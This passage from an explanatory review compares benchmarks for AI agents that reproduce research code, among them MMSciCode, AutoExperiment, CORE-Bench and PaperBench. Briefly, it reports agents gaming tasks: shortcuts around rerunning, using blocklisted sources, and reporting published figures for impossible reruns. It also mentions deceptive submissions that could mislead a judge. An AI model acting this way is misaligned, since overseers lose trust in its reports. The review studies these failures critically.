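The largest benchmark of this type, *MMSciCode* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), covers many more sciences. It contains 624 functions from 285 papers published in the journal *Nature Communications* or at the machine learning conference ICLR. The papers fall into six fields, from physics to health, but biology supplies 290 of the functions and "scientific community and society" only seven. Of the functions, 488 are in Python, 92 in R (a language for statistics) and 44 in C or C++. They average 54 lines, compared with 15 for the solutions in MHPP.

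The prompt contains about 78 words on the task and 3,000 words from the paper, so the model has far more to read than in HumanEval. However, the annotators had done much of the difficult reading. They chose the relevant excerpts, and the prompt includes the main formula, a list that links the paper's symbols to names in the code, the exact form of the output and the names of nearby functions. The model sees the file with the missing function but no other file in the project.

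Xia and colleagues had 23 models write their answers in one pass. They also tested two Claude models as agents in the Claude Code harness. The table shows some of the scores.

| Model | All | Python | R | C/C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one pass | 59.9% | 63.3% | 65.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one pass | 55.6% | 59.2% | 57.6% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, one pass | 31.7% | 31.4% | 44.6% | 9.1% |
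| Claude Haiku 4.6, agent | 82.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, agent | 88.8% | 89.8% | 88.0% | 79.5% |

A high HumanEval score does not guarantee success with research functions. Qwen2.5-Coder solves 88.4% of HumanEval but does worse on research functions. Agents also did much better than models that answered in one pass. Claude Haiku 4.6 is smaller than Sonnet 4.6, but as an agent it beat every one-pass model.

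In the error analysis by Xia and colleagues, only some failures were about science. A third were environment and execution errors, such as importing an unavailable package or calling a function that the installed version of a library no longer supports. Another 14% came from mistaken assumptions about the layout of the data, and 18% were ordinary coding mistakes. Misunderstanding the algorithm accounted for 19% and insufficient domain knowledge for 9%, and the remaining 7% were a mixture. The 9% is roughly consistent with the SciCode experiment, where background text fixed about one failed step in eight.

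### Why agents score higher

Xia and colleagues attribute the agents' lead to testing and revising. An agent could try its function on a small made-up input, read the error message and fix the fault, but it never saw the tests that determined its score. Longer reasoning alone did little. Asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason step by step before answering in one pass raised its score from 53.2% to 55.6%.

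The agents also had access to the rest of the project, which the one-pass models lacked. The experiment changed both conditions at once, so it cannot show which one produced the gain. The C and C++ scores suggest that access mattered a great deal. Of the 23 one-pass models, 21 solved between four and six of the 44 functions. GPT-5.4 solved no more of them than Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model that scored 35.1% overall. If programming skill had set the limit, the stronger models would have solved more. C and C++ projects usually define their data types in separate header files, which the prompt leaves out but an agent can open. The Sonnet agent, which had access to those files, solved 35 of the 44.

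These functions come from only 22 papers, so a few awkward projects could distort the result. They also explain only a small part of the agents' lead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 207 more functions as an agent than in one pass, and just 30 of those were in C or C++. Without the C and C++ functions, its scores would be 59.0% in one pass and 89.5% as an agent. The large share of environment and data-layout errors suggests that the same lack of context may have hurt the Python and R answers less visibly, but the scores don't show by how much.

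A smaller study gives some support to the view that context was important. *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 28 tasks from 23 language-processing papers. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each solved 42.9% of them from a prompt that already included related code from other files, but only 32.1% and 35.7%, respectively, as agents. This is weak evidence, because the differences are three tasks for GPT-4.1 and two for o4-mini, and the agents were early ones. It does show that tools don't always help when the prompt already holds most of what the model needs.

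*SCICODEPILE* (Sun, Fan and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, gives models almost no context. It turns 200 Python functions from public scientific projects into HumanEval-style problems, with no paper and no surrounding code. The problem descriptions have a median length of 304 words, compared with 51 in HumanEval. GPT-5.4-mini, the best of 15 models, solved 12.3% of the problems, compared with 52.1% of MMSciCode. The two benchmarks use different functions, so context is only one possible reason for the gap.

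Five attempts per problem raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 12.3% to 15.5%. If it had the same 12.3% chance on every problem, five attempts would have raised its score to about 48%. Instead, it failed most problems on all five attempts, which suggests that the description omits something, the test rejects good answers, or the task is beyond the model's ability. A language model wrote the tests and replaced outside software libraries with simplified stand-ins, though people reviewed all 200 problems.

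Another result from Sun and colleagues casts doubt on the 12.3% as a measure of scientific ability. They trained a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters on functions and exercises from the same collection that supplied the test problems. Its score rose from 1.9% to 9.1%, higher than 13 of the 15 full-sized models used for comparison. A model that small is unlikely to have become a better scientist than GPT-5. It probably learned the conventions of the collection, and it may have seen some of the test functions.

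### Comparison with people

Xia and colleagues recruited six people, one for each field, and gave each five problems from that field. The six participants solved 18 of the 30 problems (60.0%) without outside resources and 26 (86.7%) with textbooks and online material. They then revised their remaining wrong answers while looking at the reference solutions and reached 28 (93.3%). Since two answers were still wrong, a perfect score may not be attainable.

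MMSciCode concludes that the best agent still lags behind human experts, but this holds only against the 93.3% that people scored with the solutions at hand. The agent's 88.8% is slightly above the human open-book score, which is the more natural comparison because both could look things up. The human sample also weighted every field equally, and the agent scores 91.6% when its results are averaged the same way.

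Neither comparison can establish whether the agent or the specialists are better. With 26 successes in 30 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 95%, and the agent's score falls well inside it. Each field's human score also depends on one person. The agent seems to have performed about as well as a specialist with access to reference material, on functions that both could complete within a few hours.

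The agent's score may also be too high. All the papers date from 2024 or later, but their code was public, and Xia and colleagues tested models released as late as April 2026. Some of those models may have seen the original functions in training, and an agent able to search the web could have found them. The sharp drop on newer papers in ResearchCodeBench is a reason to take this seriously. Papers published after the models' training cutoffs would be a better test.

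### Work done before the model starts

The annotators chose papers that suited automatic testing. For MMSciCode, they wanted well-documented code in a single language, divided into clear functions, and they removed or revised problems with too many dependencies. Xiang and colleagues rejected papers with disorganised code, missing data preparation, heavy computing needs or reported problems rerunning the results. Such papers are common and would be among the hardest to replicate.

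Preparing the accepted papers took a lot of skilled labour. Xiang and colleagues spent about 12 hours on each one, isolating the algorithm in a single function, removing sources of randomness, setting up the software and writing the tests. The 21 annotators of MMSciCode spent about 1,400 hours in total, or nearly five hours per paper. A replicator has to do much of this work alone. On MMSciCode, the agent never had to decide which functions a method needs or how they should fit together, because the rest of the project already worked.

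## Rebuilding more of the code from the text: AutoExperiment

AutoExperiment can remove several functions from a project at once, whereas ResearchCodeBench and MMSciCode remove only one. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) describe the benchmark in *From Reproduction to Replication*. They chose 85 functions to delete from the working code of four machine learning papers (23, 33, 14 and 15 per paper). Each task deletes n functions from one project. The agent receives the remaining code, the command that starts the experiments, and a copy of the paper without its results. It has to write the missing functions, run the experiments and match every result to within 5%.

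If n were zero, the task would be to rerun the original code, and if n covered the whole project, it would be replication from scratch. RECLAIM also varies how much code an agent starts with, but does so by sorting papers by what was released with them. Kim and colleagues tested the easier end of this range, from one to five missing functions. Even the smallest of the four projects has 14 functions, and the code that calls the missing ones stays in place, so the agent never has to design the program.

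In one of AutoExperiment's examples, the missing function computes a loss, the number that training minimizes. The agent has to find the formula in the paper being replicated and write it in a form the training program can use. A wrong formula will often still train a model, and the mistake shows up only as a different final accuracy.

Because AutoExperiment judges the final results instead of the function's output, a function that differs harmlessly from the original can pass, whereas SciReplicate-Bench might reject it. But training involves chance, so a correct function can miss the 5% margin.

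The scores below date from June 2025 and are for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models. When Kim and colleagues published the work at the ICLR conference in 2026, they named no newer models in the abstract.

### From one missing function to two

With one function missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the tasks and GPT-4o 35.3%. With two missing, they passed 9.6% and 8.5%. With five missing, both pass rates were close to zero.

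Multiplying probabilities predicts most of this fall. If a model has the same chance p of restoring each function, and its successes are independent, it restores all n functions with probability pⁿ.

| Missing functions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, predicted | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, observed | GPT-4o, predicted | GPT-4o, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (starting point) | 36.5% | (starting point) | 35.3% |
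| 2 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 0.6% | near zero | 0.5% | near zero |

On the 94 two-function tasks, both models fell a few passes short of the calculation's prediction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed nine, against a predicted 12 or 13, and GPT-4o passed eight, against about 12. The 95% confidence interval for nine passes in 94 tasks is about 5% to 17%, which includes the predicted rate. GPT-4o's similar result adds little evidence of a real shortfall, because it faced the same tasks.

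The true shortfall may be larger than it looks, however, because both missing functions come from the same project and some projects are probably easier than others. If a model restores 60% of the functions in an easy project and 10% in a hard one, its average is 35%, and the square of that is about 12%. But it would restore 36% of the pairs in the easy project and 1% in the hard one, an average of 18.5%. Differences between projects should therefore push the two-function score above the square of the one-function score, yet the observed scores are below it.

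The average number of results to match also rose, from 6.1 per task with one missing function to 8.7 with two. This makes the tasks harder, since one result outside the margin fails the whole attempt. But it doesn't explain a score below the square of the one-function score. Squaring treats the functions as two separate tasks, which would have 12.2 results between them, more than the 8.7 the agent had to match.

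The functions may instead interfere with each other. Two functions that each shift a result by 3% would pass separately but could fail together. Each deletion also removes code that might have helped the agent write the other function, for example by showing how the project stores its data. Debugging is also harder because a fault could be in either function.

The scores at five missing functions add almost nothing to this. For a model with a 36.5% success rate on single functions, the calculation predicts less than one pass per hundred tasks, so its score would be near zero anyway. AutoExperiment at n = 5 couldn't separate these two models because both scored near the bottom, the reverse of HumanEval's saturation.

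By the same arithmetic, a model would need a 95% success rate on each function to restore all 14 functions of the smallest project half the time, and 98% for the project with 33 functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 88.8% as an agent on MMSciCode. At that rate, it would restore all 14 functions about 19% of the time, though MMSciCode checks its functions differently.

### How much the paper helps

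Kim and colleagues also ran the tasks without giving the agent the paper. When one function was missing, the agent passed 34.1% of the tasks without the paper and 35.3% with it, a difference of one function out of 85.

The surrounding code probably supplied most of what the agent needed. It shows what the function receives, what it must return to the next step, and often what it is for. General knowledge of machine learning can fill in much of the rest. Remembering the original code may also have helped, if it was in the model's training data.

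With four functions missing, agents without the paper failed every task. This comparison must rest on few passes, since even agents with the paper scored below 10% with two functions missing. Still, the result makes sense, because as more code is removed, agents can infer less of the method from what remains, and the written description becomes the only source for the rest.

A test that removes one function may therefore mostly measure how well a model completes code from its context, so a high score doesn't show that the model can turn a paper into code. Searching the paper didn't help on its own in SciReplicate-Bench either. But stronger models relied more on the paper in ResearchCodeBench, so their single-function scores may depend more on reading the paper than GPT-4o's did.

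Makers of single-function benchmarks could easily check this by running every task a second time without the paper. The difference between the two scores would show how much performance depends on reading it.

### Debugging and repeated attempts

The agents could choose their own steps, including running the program and correcting their code. Kim and colleagues compared this with a harness that takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps. GPT-4o passed 8.3% of the one-function tasks in the fixed harness and 35.3% when it could act freely, a difference of 27 percentage points. The choice between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a difference of about one point. HumanEval has models write code in one pass, so it does not test the ability to choose steps and correct code, which mattered most here.

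Debugging works best on errors that stop the program. A semantic error such as a wrong loss formula produces no error message, and in AutoExperiment the agent doesn't know what results it should get.

Pass@5 was also well above pass@1, so the agents often failed tasks they could solve on another try. Kim and colleagues suggest a verifier, a separate check that picks out the successful attempt. A real replicator can check attempts against the published results, but an agent that retries until its number looks right may have used the wrong method to get it.

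### Following many instructions at once

Removing another function from a project changes how much code the agent has to write, how much context it has left, and how many results it has to match, all at the same time. Experiments on instruction following can isolate the effect of asking for more things at once.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested models on 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleeping well, adding from one to ten rules to each task. The rules were simple enough for a script to check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. All the models got worse as the number of rules grew. GPT-4o followed every rule in 94% of its answers when there was one rule, but in only 21% when there were ten.

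This experiment allows a better test of the multiplication used above. GPT-4o kept a single rule 94% of the time, but when ten rules were present, it kept each of them only 85% of the time. Multiplying the 85% rate gives a 20% chance of keeping all ten (0.85¹⁰), almost exactly the observed figure, whereas the 94% rate gives 54% (0.94¹⁰). Harada and colleagues did this calculation for several models, with a separate rate for each rule. Their predictions for ten rules were off by an average of 34 percentage points when they used single-rule rates, and by two when they used rates measured with all ten rules present.

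So the failures were close to independent, but each rule was followed less reliably when combined with others. AutoExperiment would fit this pattern if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of getting each function right had dropped from 36.5% to about 31% when two were missing, since 0.31² is 9.6%.

Results for a few rules were a poor guide to results for many. Harada and colleagues fitted a formula to scores with up to five rules, and its predictions for ten rules were off by 15 points on average. With data for up to nine rules, the error fell to three points. A replication benchmark that stops at small tasks is a similarly poor guide to performance on larger ones.

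They also tested code by giving models 500 MBPP problems with up to six style rules attached. One rule limited lines to 79 characters, and another required a licence notice. The programs passed their unit tests about as often as before, but several models stopped following the rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed every rule in 96% of its programs when given one rule and in 1% when given six. The line limit caused most of this drop. The model kept to it 97% of the time when it was the only rule and 2% of the time when it came with the other five.

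HumanEval-type scores did not predict this. On HumanEval-Mul, a version in several programming languages, DeepSeek-V3 scored 82.6%, GPT-4o 80.5% and Qwen2.5-72B 77.3%. When given six style rules, DeepSeek-V3 followed all of them in 1% of its programs, GPT-4o in 68% and Qwen2.5-72B in 11%. Line lengths hardly matter in a replication, but many details in a methods section are like these rules in that a program can ignore them and still run.

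Checking the answers with a script was important for measuring the decline. When Harada and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge instead, it rated 65.7% of the answers as following all ten writing rules, while the script found that 21.3% did. In a replication benchmark, a judge this lenient would hide much of the difficulty.

### Newer models and more rules

Reasoning models did better in the same experiments. With its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini kept all ten writing rules 78% of the time.

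Newer models can follow more rules, but they still reach a limit. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules, and again a script checked the results. Every prompt included five structural rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the share of essays that followed every rule.

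| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |

If Claude Sonnet 5 had kept each rule as reliably with 40 rules as with 10, it would have kept all 40 about 77% of the time. Eliav reports that scores still fell to the bottom of the scale by 80 rules when only the five structural rules counted, so the added rules made the original ones harder to keep. Part of the cause may be specific to the task, because it is hard to fit dozens of required words into a short essay of a set length. The all-or-nothing score is also harsh, since one missed word among 80 rules counts as a failure.

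In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) criticizes such studies for usually changing the number of rules along with their difficulty. Kutomanov's test used only one kind of rule, which replaced one word with another in a meaningless text, and counted every replacement separately. GPT-4o mini could follow 37 or 38 of these rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. The limit fell to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. How well a model keeps track of rules therefore depends on both how many there are and how often it has to apply them.

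### Longer procedures

Tests of long procedures, such as the chained-docstring experiment with Codex, come closer to replication than lists of style rules do.

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) found that when procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of answers that carried out exactly the required number of steps fell by 57 and 54 percentage points in the two models that declined most, while some others stayed fairly stable. Models skipped steps more often as procedures got longer. Only 36.9% of the answers with the right number of steps had all of them correct.

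Skipping a step such as normalising the data is an easy way to make a semantic error in research code. Kutomanov reports similar omissions in IFScale, a test in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. When the list was long, models mostly left words out, and even the best of the 20 included only 68% of them.

In *StepBench* (2026), the model instead receives all the steps of a procedure and has to put them in order. GPT-5.6-sol got the order exactly right for 86.8% of the two-step procedures and 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Chance accounts for some of this gap, because a random guess is right half the time with two steps and almost never with nine. An answer that differs from the reference can also be workable, if some steps could come in either order. On another *StepBench* task, spotting an incorrect step, Gemini 3 Flash did better on longer procedures,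 scoring 68.5% at four steps and 80.3% at nine or more. Longer procedures may offer more context for noticing that something doesn't fit.

All these experiments probably overstate the problem for a well-organised agent, which can work through a paper one item at a time and check each before moving on. But finding the items is part of the difficulty. In an experiment Kutomanov describes, models received formatting requirements at different points in a conversation of up to 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points. Papers scatter their methods in a similar way, so an agent that first collects every setting and step into one list may miss fewer of them.

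## Running the authors' own code: CORE-Bench

AutoExperiment deletes functions from a working project, whereas CORE-Bench gives an agent all the code and data that a paper's authors released. The agent installs the software the code needs, runs the code and answers questions about the output. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) takes its tasks from 90 papers: 37 in computer science, 28 in social science and 25 in medicine, all with code in Python or R.

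### The task and its first scores

One question asks for a neural network's accuracy after its tenth round of training, and another for the correlation between two readings in a plot of kitchen air quality. Each paper has one to eight questions, and the agent passes only if it gets all of them right.

The answer key comes from the code, not from the published paper. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and accepted any number inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall:

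mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of their results, and t is 4.30 for three runs. If the runs gave accuracies of 81%, 82% and 83%, the interval would be 77% to 87%. If all three gave the same number, s would be zero and only that exact number would be marked correct. An agent can pass even when the code's output contradicts the paper, because the grading doesn't use the paper.

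Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty, which makes 270 tasks. At the middle level, the agent gets a Dockerfile, a script that builds the right software environment. The table shows the first scores on the 45 papers set aside for testing. AutoGPT was a general-purpose harness, and CORE-Agent was a version that Siegel and colleagues adapted to the benchmark.

| Level | What the agent receives | CORE-Agent with GPT-4o | AutoGPT with GPT-4o |
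|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | the output of a successful run | 60.0% | 35.6% |
| Medium | code, data, a Dockerfile and instructions | 57.8% | 37.8% |
| Hard | code, data and a README file | 21.5% | 6.7% |

These 2024 scores are long out of date, but they show which steps were difficult. CORE-Agent scored 36 points lower when it had to set up the software itself. In one failure it installed version 0.14.4 of a library when the code needed version 0.6, and it used up its budget before working out which version to use. It also struggled to read results, failing two tasks in five even when given the finished output, often because it looked at the wrong figure. GPT-4o could already solve 91% of HumanEval, so skill at writing short functions was a poor guide to skill at rerunning a paper's code.

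The papers in CORE-Bench were unusually easy to rerun. They came from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code, data and software settings as a bundle that others can run. Siegel and colleagues kept a bundle only if it ran in under 45 minutes from a fairly simple command, its results were clearly labelled, and it also worked on another machine. Ordinary papers are harder to rerun. In a 2022 challenge for machine learning papers, volunteers could fully rerun only 18 of the 28 that came with code and data.

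### From 21% to 95%

Kapoor (2025) declared the Hard level solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The *Insights* page of the Princeton leaderboard that hosts the benchmark dates the announcement to 3 December 2025, fifteen months after CORE-Bench appeared.

Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 19 of the 45 tasks (42%) in CORE-Agent. When the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, it solved 35 (78%). Carlini also noticed that the automatic grader was rejecting good answers. Some differed from the key only by tiny rounding errors, which the interval doesn't allow when all three reference runs agree. Others were answers to questions with more than one reasonable reading. Kapoor and the benchmark team checked eight such answers by hand and accepted all of them. They also dropped a task whose data was no longer online, which left 42 passes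 out of 44, or 95%. The dropped task had probably counted as a pass, since 35 plus 8 is 43.

Taking the changes in the order they happened, a better model in CORE-Agent accounts for 21 points of the 74-point rise from 21% to 95%, the new harness for 36 and the regrading for 18 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). The model's share is approximate because the team had rebuilt CORE-Agent on different software since 2024.

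The split also depends on the order. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, has scores for four Claude models in both harnesses, all before regrading.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 raised the score by 36 points in Claude Code but lowered it by nine in CORE-Agent, so the effect of the newer model depended on the harness. These are single runs on 45 tasks, where one task is worth about two points, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Kapoor guessed that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones.

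The share due to grading is easier to interpret, though only Opus 4.5 benefited from the corrected grading. The faulty grader scored the older models' answers, so their scores are probably too low as well, and the 95% isn't strictly comparable with the other scores on the leaderboard.

### Shortcuts and the corrected version

Six months later, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, used a language model to flag suspicious steps in the best agents' logs, then read the flagged logs themselves. They found faults in 31 of the 45 Hard tasks. Fifteen tasks had errors, including an answer key that gave the lowest value on an axis when the question asked for the highest. In 20 tasks, four of which also had errors, an agent could get the answer without rerunning anything, usually because the released files already contained it.

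One of their examples is a question about the label of a blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours. Such faults went unnoticed in 2024 because agents rarely got far enough to run into them.

Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added ten to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in CORE-Agent, and several OpenAI agents missed only one, so the shortcuts don't explain the near-perfect scores.

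The harness still affected scores on the corrected tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex harness but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, where Opus 4.6 got every task right. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in one release of Codex than in a later one. Opus 4.5 reached 82.1% in CORE-Agent, nearly double its 42% from December. The repaired tasks and grading probably explain part of that increase, and changes in settings may explain some of the rest. Some of the 36 points credited to Claude Code may therefore be due to faults in the benchmark.

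### Other fields and messier code

Nadgir and colleagues built a second set of 19 tasks, CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution", meaning unlike the original tasks), to check whether agents had become good at rerunning papers in general or only at CORE-Bench. Ten tasks come from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. Twelve versions of the Codex agent scored between 84% and 100%.

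With 19 tasks, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%. The last round of corrections may also have inflated the agents' scores, because Nadgir and colleagues examined only the tasks that these twelve agents had failed and removed five of them as faulty. The removals may all have been justified, but such a check can't lower a score.

The new set changes the fields but keeps the same kind of task. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, changed the quality of the material instead. They note that all of CORE-Bench's social science tasks come from one highly standardised repository. Their 54 papers came from five repositories, and the code often lacked required packages or pointed to folders that existed only on the original author's computer. They kept results only if three manual runs produced identical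 output. They also included ten tasks where missing data made a rerun impossible and the right answer was to report that.

| Agent | CORE-Bench v1.1 | Alizadeh and colleagues, tasks | Alizadeh and colleagues, whole papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 92.3% | 93.4% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 97.4% | 62.1% | 35.8% |

The agent that was slightly ahead on CORE-Bench fell more than 30 points behind. It gave no answer on 17.8% of the tasks, often because it couldn't get past a missing package or a bad file path. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since Alizadeh and colleagues blocked web searches and Nadgir and colleagues allowed them. Still, a nearly perfect score on one test of rerunning code was a bad predictor of the score on another, for the same model in the same family of harness. The best agent that Salunkhe and colleagues tested, which was not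 among those that saturated CORE-Bench, reran only 41% of recent papers with complete releases.

### People working with an agent

Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether agents save researchers time. They picked 20 papers with available code, half award-winning machine learning papers and half social science studies, and chose one published number from each as the target. Five people made 50 attempts, 25 alone and 25 with GPT-5.4 in the Codex harness. The researchers randomly assigned who attempted which paper and under which condition. People working alone could search the web but not use AI, and every attempt had a three-hour limit.

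After adjustment for differences between papers and between people, attempts without the agent took an estimated 2.11 times as long as attempts with it. The reported standard error implies a range of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. The true difference may be larger, because five of the 25 attempts without the agent hit the time limit and none of the attempts with it did.

In 19 of the 25 assisted attempts, the agent did the whole job once a person had started it. In the other six, the person contributed more. One paper's code would have trained 40 models from scratch, which the agent estimated would take more than ten days. The agent stopped to ask, and together they switched to models that the authors had already trained. In another attempt, the agent ran the code on the wrong sample of the data until the person told it to check the paper.

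The agents made the work faster, but there is no sign that they made it more accurate. Assisted attempts matched the published number in 18 of 25 cases, and solo attempts in 15 of 25, or 15 of the 20 that finished in time. A mismatch can also come from a problem with the paper, since nobody had confirmed beforehand that all the results could be rerun.

The five participants were also authors of the study. They knew when they had an agent and may have hoped it would help, which could have enlarged the measured difference, whereas the time limit would have reduced it. All five had master's degrees in data science and experience of this kind of work. The papers' code had to run in under 45 minutes, and award-winning papers may come with better code than most. A twofold speed-up is believable for small, well-kept projects, but the experiment offers little guidance on larger ones.

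### What rerunning leaves out

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents CORE-Bench as a test of whether a model can reproduce existing research, which it calls a prerequisite for original research. The benchmark asks for only a few selected results, although Anthropic describes the task as rerunning everything behind a paper. Kapoor gives this narrower task as one reason real papers may be harder to reproduce.

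CORE-Bench covers parts of a replication that HumanEval skips: setting up the software, running the code and reading the results. Nadgir and colleagues counted 122 obstacles in the assisted attempts of the speed experiment: 74 during setup, 40 while running the code and eight while extracting or reporting results.

But CORE-Bench doesn't test whether an agent can turn a written method into code. The agent doesn't have to read the method, fill its gaps or design the program, because it starts with the authors' finished code. On the Hard level, it doesn't even get the paper.

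The logs provide weak evidence of how much harder those steps are. When the original code wouldn't run, some agents repaired it, and 95.2% of 269 such runs succeeded. In 59 other runs the agent gave up on the original and wrote its own version, and 67.8% succeeded. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred. Agents presumably rewrote code when they were already in trouble, so the comparison overstates how much rewriting itself lowers the success rate. But they could still read the original while they wrote, which a replicator working from the paper alone can't do.

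CORE-Bench also doesn't test whether an agent can judge if a result deserves belief. Nadgir and colleagues had five agents rate their confidence after each of several repeated runs. The agents passed 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%, and their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A benchmark's answer key makes up for this, but a replicator has no such key, and access to the published number can cause another problem. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the paper to the materials, Claude Code improved slightly overall, from 93.4% to 94.5%. But on the ten tasks that were impossible to rerun, it said so only 63.3% of the time, compared with 100% without the paper, and tended to report the published figure instead.

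## Replicating whole machine learning papers: PaperBench

In PaperBench, an agent gets a machine learning paper without the authors' code and has to write all the code itself. OpenAI released the benchmark in April 2025. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) drew its 20 papers from the talks and "spotlights" of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The papers cover 12 topics, including reinforcement learning and robustness, and replicating one takes an expert at least several days.

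### What the agent has to submit

The agent receives the paper and an addendum in which one of the authors clarifies points the paper leaves open. It can use the web, except for blocklisted sites that hold the authors' code or other people's replications. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for blocked addresses, found that 10 of 646 runs had used forbidden material, and gave those runs a score of zero.

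The agent submits a folder of code with a script that should run every experiment. The graders copy the folder to a fresh machine and run the script there. A result counts only if that run produces it, so an agent gets no credit for including a file of the paper's numbers in the folder.

This task includes nearly every step of a replication, from reading the method to comparing results. The main exception is filling in missing details, because the addendum supplies some of them. The selection of papers also made the task easier. Starace and colleagues excluded papers that gave too little detail to replicate, needed several machines for one experiment, relied on closed models such as GPT-4 or required new data from people. They then asked for help with 42 suitable papers and used the 20 whose authors agreed.

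### From 8,316 criteria to one score

Each paper has a tree-shaped rubric. The criterion at the top is that the agent has replicated the paper's core contributions. Below it are branches for the parts of the work, which divide further until each criterion is small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. For example, one paper introduces a method that feeds rewards into a neural network, and one criterion in its rubric is that the code sorts those rewards into 32 bins as the paper describes. Two engineers drafted each rubric and one of the paper's authors corrected it, which took many tens of hours per paper. The agent never sees the rubric.

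The lowest criteria are of three types:

- Code development (3,674 criteria): the source code appears to implement something correctly.
- Execution (4,076): the script actually ran a particular experiment.
- Result match (566): the output agrees with a result in the paper.

A grader marks each of these as met (1) or not met (0). The score of any branch is the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

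score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score of each item below the branch and wᵢ is its weight, which reflects the item's importance to the paper. The same calculation repeats up the tree to give one score for the paper.

Suppose a paper's rubric has two branches, one for the method with weight 3 and one for the main experiment with weight 2.

| Branch | Criterion | Type | Weight in branch | Met? | Share of total |
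|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method (3) | The encoder follows the paper | code | 2 | yes | 40% |
| Method (3) | The training loss follows the paper | code | 1 | no | 20% |
| Experiment (2) | Code for the experiment exists | code | 1 | yes | 10% |
| Experiment (2) | The experiment ran | execution | 1 | yes | 10% |
| Experiment (2) | The accuracy matches | result | 2 | no | 20% |

The method branch scores 2/3 and the experiment branch 2/4, so the attempt scores (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 2/4) / 5 = 60%, even though the training loss is wrong and the accuracy doesn't match. An all-or-nothing test would score this attempt zero.

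Starace and colleagues deliberately gave partial credit. Result criteria alone would be enough to define a replication, but agents graded only on them would have scored close to zero, and small improvements would not have shown in their scores.

The benchmark score is the plain average over the 20 papers, so each paper counts equally no matter how many of the 8,316 criteria it supplies. A paper on neural networks that solve differential equations supplies 1,963 of them, and the shortest rubric has 69.

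### A model as judge

Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used a language model instead. For each criterion, the model is given the paper, the criterion and the submitted files, or only the most relevant files if there are too many, and grades whether the submission meets the criterion. Grading one submission cost about $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini, while they estimated about $1,200 for a human expert.

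PaperBench tested its AI judge on human-graded partial replications of five papers. It scored the judge by F1, which combines precision (the share of criteria the judge passed that deserved to pass) with recall (the share of deserving criteria that the judge passed). A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.49 in this test. The o3-mini judge scored 0.83, and o1 scored 0.84 at more than twelve times the cost.

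The judge's accuracy depended on what it had to check:

| Judge | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| o1 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Deciding whether unfamiliar code follows a paper is hard without running it, unlike comparing two numbers. Unit tests like HumanEval's can't help, because nobody can write them in advance for a program that the agent designs.

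Starace and colleagues call the judge "a reasonable stand-in for a human judge", though less accurate than an expert. Five papers are a small sample for that conclusion. The judge reads the agent's documentation along with its code, so a confident but wrong description could mislead it. Starace and colleagues leave tests with deliberately deceptive submissions to future work.

### The 2025 scores

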